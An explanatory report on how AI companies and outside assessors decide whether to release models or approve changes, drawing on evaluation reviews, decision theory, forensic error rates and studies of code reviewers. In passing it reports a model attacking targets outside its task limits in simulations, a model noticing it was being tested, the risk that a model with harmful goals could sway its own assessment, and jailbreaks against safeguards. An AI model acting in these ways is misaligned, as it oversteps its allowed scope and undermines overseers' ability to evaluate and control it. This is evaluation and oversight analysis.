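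Anthropic admitted that its case was weaker than for any earlier model and that it was in a "gray zone". It also limited the consequences of being wrong. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a certain level of security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. It decided to prepare the written case anyway, much as it had earlier adopted precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

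However, in its February risk report, Anthropic also used the survey to support the broader claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was "very low". A survey that can support a cautious decision about safeguards may not be strong enough evidence for that claim.

### METR's review of the survey

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the risk report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish that.

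The most serious problem with the survey was its answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% had to choose the same answer. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting employees write in any percentage.

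The blogger thezvi made the same objection more strongly in *Claude Opus 4.6*, arguing that Anthropic was supposed to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and that even a 10% chance would mean it had failed to do so. Thezvi also asked how many employees would have had to answer "yes" to change the decision. Anthropic had not set a number, but it wrote in the system card that it would expect many such answers, from most or all areas of the company, if a model had really crossed the threshold.

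METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title mentioned "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for the next level of protections, and its first sentence described employees' answers as a main input for "ruling out or in" that level. The label on the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both the wording and the small number of participants minor problems.

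The follow-up conversations could also have introduced a bias. Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so the conversations could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. If some of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question, or would have become less confident on reflection, this went unnoticed because Anthropic didn't follow up with them. thezvi suspected that the conversations might have amounted to reminding people how important it was not to answer "yes". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

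METR found that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer as a "no". One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. Anthropic had also asked the staff to assume only "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but left out the word "modest" in the risk report, which made their answers sound more reassuring than they were. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

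METR also objected to the argument itself, which a better survey would not have resolved. Anthropic treated the risk as low because the model could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. METR agreed with four of the five main claims it identified in this part of the report, but was uncertain whether the lack of full automation was enough to make the risk low.

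METR accepted the overall conclusion because it had evidence beyond the original risk report. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have known this about public use when it released the model. If METR had seen only the evidence in that report, it would probably have disagreed. So Anthropic's judgement was probably correct, but METR's agreement is not good evidence that the same process would have caught a more capable model.

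thezvi similarly thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its decision process was breaking down. The same commentary quotes a harsher view from Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to halt AI development temporarily.

### How much outside assessors see

In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave another reason to want outside tests. Its staff had used the model to fix problems in the software that tested it and to analyse the results, often under time pressure. A model with harmful goals could use such access to influence its own assessment. Anthropic found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had such goals, but expects the problem to grow as models improve.

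According to thezvi, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had only three working days to test an early version of the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have enough time to reach a formal assessment. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo could not easily tell whether the model's good behaviour was genuine.

Other reviewers judge the company's written case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses a separate argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the organisations using it. The review found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR was much more critical of the staff survey. This difference suggests that it judges each argument on its merits.

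Outside review is still partly at the company's discretion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that it had not, and recommends that it at least request one next time.

### Three assessments of GPT-6 Astra

A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is easier to test than its effect on AI research, because an attack on a test network either succeeds or fails. Three organisations assessed this ability in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

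A model can reach OpenAI's highest rating, "Critical", in two ways. It could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It released Astra in September with stronger protections, including what it described as universal monitoring of the model's actions and written reasoning.

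*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests by Irregular, an outside security company. Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws, and Irregular concluded that attackers could use it to threaten real systems. Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack, compared with 94% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but was hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection (52% against 51%). Irregular did not see it succeed against targets with the strongest defences.

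AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, describes a harder test, in which models attacked an imitation company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI thought this supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. However, the network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

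Irregular's finding may be consistent with the rating, even though both parts of OpenAI's definition require success against well-defended targets. OpenAI had announced only that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and a model that fails against one set of targets may succeed against another. AISI and Irregular also used different tests, so their results do not show how often two assessors would disagree about the same evidence.

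AISI supported the rating, but that support does not extend to the decision to release the model. A "Critical" model is dangerous to release unless its safeguards work, and AISI had turned off the cyber safeguards for its test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use. OpenAI tested the safeguards itself with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether refusing 91.5% is enough depends on how often attackers can try again and whether other safeguards stop them.

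AISI had also tested Astra for a different problem before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that in simulated cybersecurity tests, the model attacked targets outside the limits of its task more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. This finding neither supports nor contradicts the "Critical" rating, which depends on what a model can do, not what it tends to do. AISI published the finding more than three weeks after OpenAI released the model.

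### Agreement without a blind repeat

No AI company appears to have published a blind repeat of a release decision. In a blind repeat, a second group receives the same evidence and decides without knowing the first group's answer, as the British ethics committees did with the trial of premature babies. METR read Anthropic's conclusion before it began its review. AISI published its support for OpenAI's rating about three months after OpenAI announced it. People may lean towards an answer they already know, so outsiders who have seen a company's conclusion probably agree with it more often than they would if they decided independently.

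There are also too few cases to estimate a rate of agreement. Even if outsiders had decided independently and agreed with the company in three cases out of three, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 29% to 100%.

METR's criticisms are more informative than its agreement because it had reasons to be gentle. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but did not do so or remove anything from the text. It had also allowed METR to talk publicly about the review while it was under way, which would have made a veto conspicuous. The miscounted answer is the strongest finding because anyone with the survey records could check it. The mistake was still in the published risk report after Anthropic's internal review.

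These cases are unlikely to be typical of release decisions. OpenAI explained the April update in such detail because it had gone wrong in public. If users were slower to notice a fault in an update, the company might never investigate how it was approved. All the models discussed here were also eventually released, so they provide no evidence about false rejections. To study those, a company would have to record the models and updates it held back and later test whether they would have been safe to release.

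## Leaving a change unresolved

When testers felt uneasy about the flattering ChatGPT update, OpenAI's approvers could have recorded an unresolved outcome, a decision that the current evidence justifies neither approving nor rejecting a change.

A reviewer leaves a change unresolved after judging that the evidence is insufficient to approve or reject it. Conditional approval also leaves work to do, but the approver has already decided that the change can go ahead once someone makes the listed corrections. When a committee member abstains, the other members can still approve the change. A change that sits unread in a queue for a month is delayed rather than unresolved, because nobody has made any judgement about it.

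### What runs in the meantime

While a change is unresolved, some version of the system still has to run, and the default state is whatever stays in force until someone decides. Keeping the old version works like a temporary rejection, while running the new version under extra safeguards works like a temporary approval. Two companies could therefore record the same change as unresolved even though one exposed millions of users to it and the other exposed nobody.

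Keeping the old version is often, but not always, the cautious choice. When ChatGPT was flattering its users, the proposed change was a rollback, and leaving the rollback unresolved would have prolonged the harm.

### Chow's rule

When a change is left unresolved, staff spend time on more tests, and users go without the change even if it is good. Chow, who studied automatic recognition systems, worked out when withholding a decision justifies such losses. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of the rule, which is that a system should withhold a decision if the expected loss from deciding is at least as large as the loss from withholding. By the same rule, a reviewer should decide on a change only when the expected loss from error is smaller than the loss from deferring.

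If every error costs the same, this becomes a limit on the chance of being wrong. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the limit to three costs:

highest acceptable chance of error = (cost of deferring − cost of a correct decision) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct decision)

Suppose a correct decision has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 100, and deferring has a loss of 20. A reviewer should then approve a change if the chance that it is harmful is below 20%, reject it if the chance is above 80%, and leave it unresolved in between. If deferring had a loss above 50, the reviewer should always decide, because the likelier option is wrong at most half the time and so has an expected loss of at most 50.

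For AI changes, the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose that approving a harmful change costs 100, rejecting a harmless one costs 10, and leaving a change unresolved costs 5. The reviewer can then compare the expected cost of each answer:

| Chance that the change is harmful | Approve | Reject | Leave unresolved | Cheapest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 9.8 | 5 | Approve |
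| 20% | 20 | 8 | 5 | Leave unresolved |
| 60% | 60 | 4 | 5 | Reject |

Given these losses, the reviewer should approve a change if the chance that it is harmful is below 5%, reject it if the chance is above 50%, and otherwise wait. If waiting were not an option, the reviewer should reject the change with a 20% chance of harm, even though it is probably harmless. The option to wait therefore protects good changes from rejection as well as stopping bad ones.

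Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer knows the exact probability of harm, which nobody does. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong. If a reviewer thinks the chance of harm is 4% when it is really 10%, approving the change has an expected loss of 10, twice that of waiting. But small errors often don't matter because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision depends only on which side of a limit the probability falls. Someone who is sure that the chance of harm is below 5% doesn't need to know whether it is 1% or 3%.

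Waiting is also worthwhile only if it is likely to produce an answer. Suppose the extra tests settle the matter half the time and otherwise leave the reviewer with the same 20% chance of harm. The expected loss from waiting is then 5 plus half of the 8 lost by rejecting the change, or 9 in total. This is more than the 8 lost by rejecting the change immediately, so the reviewer should reject it without waiting.

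The right default state also depends on the probability of harm. Suppose the cost of 5 is for waiting with the old version in place. The company could instead run the new version with safeguards that cost 2 and prevent 90% of the harm. At a 20% chance of harm, this costs 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 4, which is better than keeping the old version. At 40% it costs 6, which is worse. If the safeguards prevent only half of the harm, running the new version at a 20% chance of harm costs 12, which is worse than rejecting it.

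### Provisional opinions and their relatives

Several fields have an answer between yes and no, but they use it differently:

| Answer | Default state | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional opinion (ethics committees) | The study does not start | Researchers revise the application or reply, and the committee looks again |
| Hold (stage-gate) | The project pauses | Managers return to it later |
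| Recycle (stage-gate) | The project stays at its present stage | The team does more work on it |
| Revise and resubmit (journals) | The paper stays unpublished | Authors revise it, and the editor decides again |
| Inconclusive (forensic examination) | The examiner supports neither side | Often nothing, unless better evidence turns up |

*Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, 2016) reports that British ethics committees gave provisional opinions on 71% of the applications they considered at full committee meetings in 2015. The committees approved 24%, mostly with minor conditions, and rejected 5%.

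After researchers revised their applications, 99.9% of those with provisional opinions were approved, though this figure may leave out researchers who gave up. So a provisional opinion is usually closer to a conditional approval with a second look than to real doubt about whether a study should happen. Many of the problems are also minor. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a study in which 87% of applications that were not approved at first review had faults such as missing information, spelling mistakes or contradictions between documents.

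Committees differ in how often they use this option. One committee in the study gave provisional opinions only 25% of the time in 2012, a rate so low that the researchers could not find another committee to match it.

### How to count an inconclusive answer

Forensic science has better data on unresolved outcomes, because researchers can test examiners on evidence whose source is known. A fingerprint examiner compares a print from a crime scene with one from a known person and decides that they came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Firearms examiners do the same with marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases.

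In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 fingerprint examiners gave 14,224 responses to 300 pairs of prints. To and Cuellar (2026) explain in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that each examiner received 80 pairs from different fingers and 20 from the same finger, without knowing the proportions. In *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*, Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) tested 173 firearms examiners on 8,640 comparisons. They chose guns and ammunition to make the task hard, and compared only guns of the same make and model.

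The error rates in both studies depend heavily on what one does with the inconclusive answers. The table gives three versions, calculated from the published results:

| Evidence | Inconclusives excluded | Counted as correct | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same finger | 6.3% | 5.0% | 26% |
| Fingerprints, different fingers | 0.3% | 0.2% | 16% |
| Bullets, same gun | 3.7% | 2.9% | 23% |
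| Bullets, different guns | 2.0% | 0.7% | 66% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 2.3% | 1.8% | 26% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 1.9% | 0.9% | 52% |

The fingerprint figures omit about one in six responses, in which the examiner judged the crime-scene print useless before comparing it. Counting those as errors too would raise the last column to about 37% for prints from the same finger and 30% for prints from different fingers.

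Someone could report from the same bullet data either that examiners wrongly matched bullets from different guns only 0.7% of the time or that they failed to tell such bullets apart 66% of the time. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but the first matters to a suspect who fears a false match, and the second to one who hopes the examiner will clear their gun.

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to count inconclusive answers in error rates. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, reviewed eight articles on this and found proposals for nearly every option, including counting an inconclusive answer as an error only when the evidence was good enough for a definite one. They consider an inconclusive answer neither correct nor incorrect, because the examiner has made no claim about the source. To illustrate the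 weakness of error rates, they describe an imaginary method that always answers "inconclusive", and so never makes an error but is useless.

Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing how often examiners give each answer for each kind of evidence. An AI company could do the same with test changes, reporting what share of harmful changes and what share of harmless ones its reviewers approve, reject and leave unresolved. These shares are more informative than any single error rate, and readers can calculate all three versions in the table from them.

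Inconclusive answers can also be informative. In one test, firearms examiners gave them for 65% of the bullet comparisons involving different guns but only 20% of those involving the same gun. An inconclusive answer in that test was therefore evidence that the bullets came from different guns, and a juror would be wrong to treat it as neutral.

Laboratory policy may be part of the explanation. Some laboratories let examiners rule out a gun only on the basis of features that vary between makes and models. Since every comparison in the test involved guns of the same make and model, examiners who followed that policy would have had little choice but to answer "inconclusive". A company's unresolved outcomes could be skewed in the same direction if, for example, its reviewers needed a senior manager's permission to reject a change but not to postpone it.

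### Whether examiners agree on when to use it

Researchers can check an examiner's definite answer against the true source, but they can't check in the same way whether the evidence was good enough for a definite answer. The best available substitute is to see whether other examiners, or the same examiner later, make the same choice.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on pairs of prints they had judged seven months earlier. When the prints came from different fingers, examiners repeated 91% of their correct exclusions but only 73% of their decisions not to reach a conclusion. When the prints came from the same finger, they repeated about 90% of each of their correct identifications and their decisions not to reach a conclusion, perhaps because more of those prints were obviously too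 poor to use. Most changes of mind were about whether the examiners had enough information.

Before comparing prints, examiners classified the crime-scene print as useful for identification, useful only for ruling someone out, or useless. They were least consistent about the middle category, repeating only 55% of those answers, compared with 93% of their "useful for identification" answers and 85% of their "useless" ones.

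Examiners had some idea of which identifications they were less likely to repeat. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated as easy or of medium difficulty, compared with 69% of those they had rated as difficult. If people who review AI changes have similar insight, asking them how hard each decision was could help a company choose which changes to examine again.

Firearms examiners disagreed more. Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*, looked at later rounds of the same firearms test, in which examiners received some sets of bullets a second time or received sets that a colleague had already judged. The forms offered three grades of inconclusive, which the table treats as one answer:

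| Who gave the two answers | Disagreement on bullets from the same gun | Disagreement on bullets from different guns |
|---|---|---|
| The same examiner twice | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Two different examiners | 27.6% | 45.4% |

For bullets from different guns, two examiners agreed 55% of the time. Given how often they used each answer, they would have agreed on slightly more than half of these sets by chance, so kappa was probably below 0.1. Examiners agreed little more than chance would predict on which of these comparisons lacked enough evidence for an answer.

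Yet individual examiners were fairly consistent with themselves. This suggests that examiners, or their laboratories, have stable but different standards for what counts as enough. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) similarly attributed variation between fingerprint examiners to implicit personal thresholds. Under Chow's rule, two reviewers who estimate the same chance of harm can still give different answers because they assume different costs. A company could reduce this disagreement by writing down the costs, or at least the limits, that it wants reviewers to use. Written limits would help less with borderline cases in which the same reviewer gives different answers on different occasions.

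### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether it needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic's rules required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rules also required them for any model that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

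Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company could not settle the question. Anthropic had judged its previous top model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold. But Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4, and noted that judging a model takes longer the closer it gets to a threshold.

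Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections while the evaluation continued. The protections included stronger security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are AI models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block dangerous answers. Anthropic could remove or relax the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Anthropic had therefore approved the release without resolving which side of the threshold the model was on. By default, the new model ran under extra safeguards. This is a sensible choice under Chow's rule if the safeguards work well, because wrongly treating the model as safe could contribute to a catastrophe, while wrongly treating it as dangerous would waste some computing power and block some legitimate questions.

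Two earlier steps made this choice possible. Anthropic had begun preparing the protections after releasing Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether the next model would need them. It had also determined that Opus 4 did not need the even stricter ASL-4 protections. Without that finding, the extra safeguards might have been inadequate even if they worked as designed.

The weak point is the effectiveness of the safeguards. Anthropic expected that their first version would "almost certainly not be perfect", and its testing had found a few potentially effective ways around the classifiers, which it said it knew how to fix. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. If Opus 4 was above the threshold and could give serious help with a chemical weapon, the other safeguards would have had to prevent it from doing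 so.

In its announcement, Anthropic did not set a date for the decision or say who would make it. Once the stricter protections were running, it also had less reason to hurry, because the model would stay on the market either way. The delay is tolerable if the safeguards are adequate for a model above the threshold, but if they are not, an open-ended evaluation can keep a false approval in place indefinitely.

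### Code that reviewers cannot verify in time

Software reviewers face a smaller version of this problem whenever they run out of time to check part of a change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners what they typically do when one part of a change is probably not wrong but they cannot verify it in time. Each answered once for code written by people and once for code written mainly by AI:

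| Typical response | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| It varies | 5.0% | 5.4% |

The same doubt would lead some reviewers to let human-written code run and others to block it. Far fewer would approve AI-written code, but fewer would also ask for specific evidence. When reviewers block a change without asking for evidence, its author has little idea of what to do next.

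One reason may be that reviewers feel they have nobody to ask. When checking complicated logic, 71% of respondents said they would ask the author of human-written code to clarify it, but only 50% would ask the person who had prompted the AI. More respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to stop reviewing AI-generated code (29%) than human-written code (15%).

These are reports of what people think they do, and their behaviour may differ. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to some code. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. So a reviewer may intend to block unverified AI code and still approve it when it is complex.

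Reviewers also put off some changes before reading them properly. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a companion paper from the same survey, Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked what makes people defer or skip AI-written changes. The most common reason was a vague or generic description, which 65% selected. Missing tests and very large changes that nobody had split into parts were each selected by 51%. Thirteen percent of respondents said they now review AI-written changes last.

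Some of these deferrals are reasonable, because a reviewer can't judge a change that nobody has explained. But unless the reviewer records the reason and tells the author, the deferral only delays the change, and a change that needs more evidence looks the same as one that nobody wants to read.

### Weak judgement, silent verdicts and backlogs

One objection to unresolved outcomes is that they let reviewers avoid difficult decisions. Swofford and colleagues quote a 2019 article by Dror and Langenburg that called "inconclusive" an "easy way out" when the evidence is good enough for an answer. *The Neglected Error* (2024) adds that calling a forensic comparison inconclusive instead of ruling out a match could artificially lower the measured rate of wrong exclusions. Similarly, a person reviewing AI changes whose bonus depended on avoiding false approvals could get a perfect record by leaving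 every change unresolved.

To test whether reviewers leave changes unresolved because they are uncertain, a company would need to include some changes with known answers. Leaving a random fifth of changes unresolved would not alter a reviewer's error rate on the rest, but leaving the uncertain ones unresolved would lower it. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), Chow showed that under his rule for deferring decisions, the first deferrals prevent the most errors and further ones bring diminishing returns. If a reviewer defers many changes but is no more accurate on the others, the deferrals are probably not about uncertainty.

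An unresolved change may also be approved or rejected in effect, without anyone deciding. If the new version keeps running, users come to depend on it, and withdrawing it becomes harder over time. If the old version stays, the people behind the change may abandon it. The companion survey paper cites a study by Li and colleagues in which a lack of response from maintainers was one reason contributors abandoned their code changes.

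A backlog grows when a team leaves more changes unresolved than it later settles. If a team receives 40 changes a week, leaves ten of them unresolved and settles eight from its backlog, it will have about 100 unresolved changes after a year. In the survey, 78% of respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common, so many teams may already be near this point.

A backlog also makes each deferral more harmful, because every change waits longer. In the earlier example, leaving a change unresolved carried a loss of 5, and the reviewer should have waited whenever the chance of harm was between 5% and 50%. If the loss rises to 8, that range shrinks to between 8% and 20%. Above about 9, waiting is never worthwhile. Reviewers with a long queue may therefore be right to decide on the evidence they have, even though they would decide better with more.

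Official statistics can leave out part of the wait for a decision. British ethics committees must give an opinion within 60 days, and they consistently meet this target, but the 60 days exclude the time between a committee's provisional opinion and the researchers' reply.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues tested one way to reduce these delays. Six committees got an ethics officer, who looked for problems in applications before the review and was supposed to discuss them with the researchers. These committees issued no fewer provisional opinions than 18 similar committees and were not significantly faster. The officer and the researchers had no contact before the review in 31% of cases, so the test does not rule out a benefit from finding problems early. But the committees could still insist on seeing a revised application, and they usually did.

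### What an unresolved decision should record

These objections suggest recording four things whenever a gate leaves a change unresolved. Each takes little effort to record and addresses a specific problem, though nobody appears to have tested them together.

The record should name the version that will run while the change is unresolved, so that approvers know whether they are temporarily rejecting or approving the change. If the new version will run, the record should list the extra safeguards and the reasons for expecting them to work.

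A reviewer who leaves a change unresolved should describe the missing evidence and the results that would lead to approval or rejection. A reviewer who cannot describe any such evidence probably has no reason to wait. This requirement makes it harder to leave a change unresolved just to avoid a difficult decision, and it gives the author of the change something to work on.

One named person should be responsible for getting the evidence needed to resolve a change. Otherwise, the author and reviewer may each wait for the other to get it. Similarly, 42% of respondents in the companion survey paper wanted to see that a known person would maintain AI-written code before they would begin reviewing it.

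Finally, the record needs an expiry date and a statement of what happens then. For the flattering ChatGPT update, it might have read:

- **Default state:** the previous model stays in use.
- **Missing evidence:** a comparison of how often the old and new models flatter users in 200 long conversations. Approve if the new model is no worse, and reject if it is clearly worse.
- **Owner:** the head of model behaviour.
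- **Expiry:** Friday at noon. Without a result by then, the update is rejected.

When the time for a decision runs out, the old version should not automatically stay in place. If the unresolved change repairs a safeguard that attackers are already getting around, the old version may be more dangerous, and the record could require a senior manager to decide that day. For AI-written code, some survey respondents wanted teams to close a stalled change and reopen it only when someone supplied the evidence. Extensions could also depend on evidence, so an owner who wanted more time would have to explain what the first period had revealed and why another would be more likely to settle the question.

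## How scrutiny declines when reviewers approve often

A developer who works with an AI coding agent may approve dozens of its changes in a week, most of them harmless. Psychologists use the term "habituation" for a response that weakens as a stimulus is repeated. A reviewer who habituated would check changes less carefully after approving many similar ones. Public records of code reviews now cover enough months for researchers to test for this effect.

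### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They wrote the reviews over about seven months in 2025, for public projects with some following.

A reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes, or only comment. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order, split them into tenths, and pooled the results. The comment-only row is calculated from the other two outcomes.

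| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. Among reviews that gave a verdict, the share of approvals rose from 71% to 88%.

Fifty-two percent of reviewers approved more often in the second half of their reviews than in the first, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

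Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of the agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. A general loss of strictness is therefore unlikely to explain that rise. However, this comparison uses monthly totals. Although 728 people reviewed both kinds of code, too few had enough reviews for Yu and colleagues to compare how each person treated the two over time.

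### Earned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. They may have had too much to review and let more through to keep up. Or approving may have become a habit, so they stopped looking closely even when they had time.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers' workload is growing. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which is consistent with a backlog. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of online discussions among software practitioners, one practitioner complains that AI has multiplied the code to review but "the number of reviewers hasn't changed". Yu and colleagues, however, found no clear link between how long a review took to arrive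 and whether it was an approval.

They favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because reviewers who became more approving also tended to write fewer comments (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that if trust alone explained the change, reviewers would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before.

Comments measure inspection only indirectly, which weakens this argument. A reviewer who reads every line of a good pull request may have nothing to say about it, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Many comments on AI-written code are also not evaluations. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that people often use comments to steer the agent. A reviewer who learned to give the agent clearer tasks would need fewer such comments and would probably get better code.

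Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from improvements in the agents over time. For each reviewer, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the date and the number of earlier reviews. Experience predicted approval, while the date hardly mattered. But a reviewer's count of earlier reviews can only rise over time, and half of the reviewers had written about 17 reviews or fewer, so the model had little information to separate the two effects. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that the experience effect also persists after allowing for the size of the pull request, but that analysis used the same reviews, so it is not independent confirmation.

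Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the quality of the code, so the rise in approvals could reflect either better code or weaker scrutiny. Independent experts could help distinguish the two by checking a sample of the pull requests to find what share of the flawed ones reviewers had approved early on and later. If that share had stayed at 10%, reviewers would be as strict as before, and the rise in approvals would come from better code. An increase from 10% to 20% would mean that scrutiny had declined. Researchers could then compare the same reviewers in busy and quiet weeks to find out whether workload or habit was responsible.

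### What a 97% approval rate shows

Coding agents also ask people for small approvals as they work, such as permission to run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

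Many users may well click through reflexively, as Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests, but an approval rate cannot show this. If 30 out of 1,000 commands should be rejected, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Someone who rejected 30 commands at random would also approve 97%, but would on average stop only about one of the bad ones. If only five of the 1,000 commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%, and a user who approved 97% would be rejecting too many.

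Users reject an agent's plans much more often, turning down 39% of them, so they don't approve everything. But the difference doesn't prove that they read the prompts carelessly, because people can reasonably disagree with a plan far more often than with a command to list the files in a folder.

Some users stop approving each step and supervise in another way. The Decoder reported on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of 9% compared with 5%, so many were evidently still watching it.

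Even an attentive user may be unable to judge an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files, and attributes 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 of these cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (a few cases must involve both). For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

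### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic has also run an experiment in which the correct decision was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

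This is the most direct evidence that people check less carefully after many approvals, but the decline accounts for only a small part of the problem. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and shorter sessions would not have fixed that.

The decline could have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command would appear. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so those who saw the dangerous command early may have been more suspicious of every command rather than better at spotting dangerous ones.

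Testers may have been more careless than developers at work, since they had no code of their own to lose, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the experiment to support a product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

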